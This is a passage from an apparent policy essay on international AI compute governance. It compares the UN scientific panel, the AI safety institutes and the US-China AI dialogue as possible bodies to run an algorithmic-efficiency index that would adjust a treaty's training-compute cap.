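The UN panel has the broadest membership, but efficiency would be a small part of its work. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including agriculture, human rights and child safety. Its role is scientific, not regulatory, and a fuller report is expected in 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. The United States looks unlikely to support giving the panel a binding role, since President Trump has declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted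 in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese support alone wouldn't be enough, because the index has to bind both countries.

The safety institutes have the most relevant experience. In joint tests, several institutes examine the same model and compare results, much as the three teams would routinely do. Scholefield and colleagues would go much further and let a network of institutes pause the development of models with unacceptable risks. They also quote the UK institute's warning that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Tests for an efficiency index can be less demanding than tests for certification, since the panel would compare models at a fixed score. The more serious obstacle is that China is outside the network. The network therefore couldn't serve as the panel, though the neutral team could borrow its staff and methods.

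### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The dialogue includes the two governments that matter most. Its first session was in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

When the two governments formally announced the dialogue later that month, they used different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry didn't adopt it. This difference is harmless, but a similar disagreement over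 the definition of training compute would produce two different caps.

The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

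The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session would take place on 27 November. None of the results announced before then dealt with training compute or algorithmic efficiency.

The incident channel may be the most useful part. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it would probably need dedicated technical staff. Each country would also need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to share. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An efficiency panel would need all of this too. If the channel gets permanent staff, they could try joint measurements on openly released models without committing either government to a cap.

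### Would the panel fail anyway?

According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire told a panel discussion that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Under an efficiency index, these governments would have to share some of their most sensitive commercial information and then accept a lower compute limit because of it.

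Even honest experts could miss training methods that a country keeps secret, because no instrument can detect an efficient training method from abroad the way seismometers can detect a large nuclear test. In the example of countries A and B, all three teams might measure every declared model correctly and agree on a figure of 3, yet miss B's secret methods. Their agreement would make the figure look more reliable than it was.

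The objection about present relations is weaker than it seems, because a panel will exist only if there is a treaty first. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist today. Two governments that had agreed to ban their largest training runs and let inspectors into their data centres would already have accepted something far more intrusive than an efficiency test.

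Given such a treaty, the panel doesn't have to be very accurate to be better than a frozen cap. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year and a timid panel reports only a 3-fold improvement, the cap will be 4 times too high after two years, compared with 36 times if it were frozen. But a preset schedule that divides the cap by 3 each year would do just as well, at no cost and without exposing any secrets.

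The panel is worth having only if progress departs from the schedule. If the true factor rose to 20 and the panel again estimated it at half its true value, the cap would be 4 times too high after two years, compared with 44 times under the schedule. Published estimates differ so widely that a large departure is likely, which is a strong argument for even a mediocre panel.

Hidden methods are a harder problem. Using the 80th percentile leaves some margin for them, and the interviews and whistleblowers that Scher and colleagues would use to find banned research could also lead the panel to methods no company had declared. A government determined to hide a tenfold gain in a secret programme might still succeed, but it would also be breaking the MIRI draft's ban on research, and a more accurate index would do little to restrain it.
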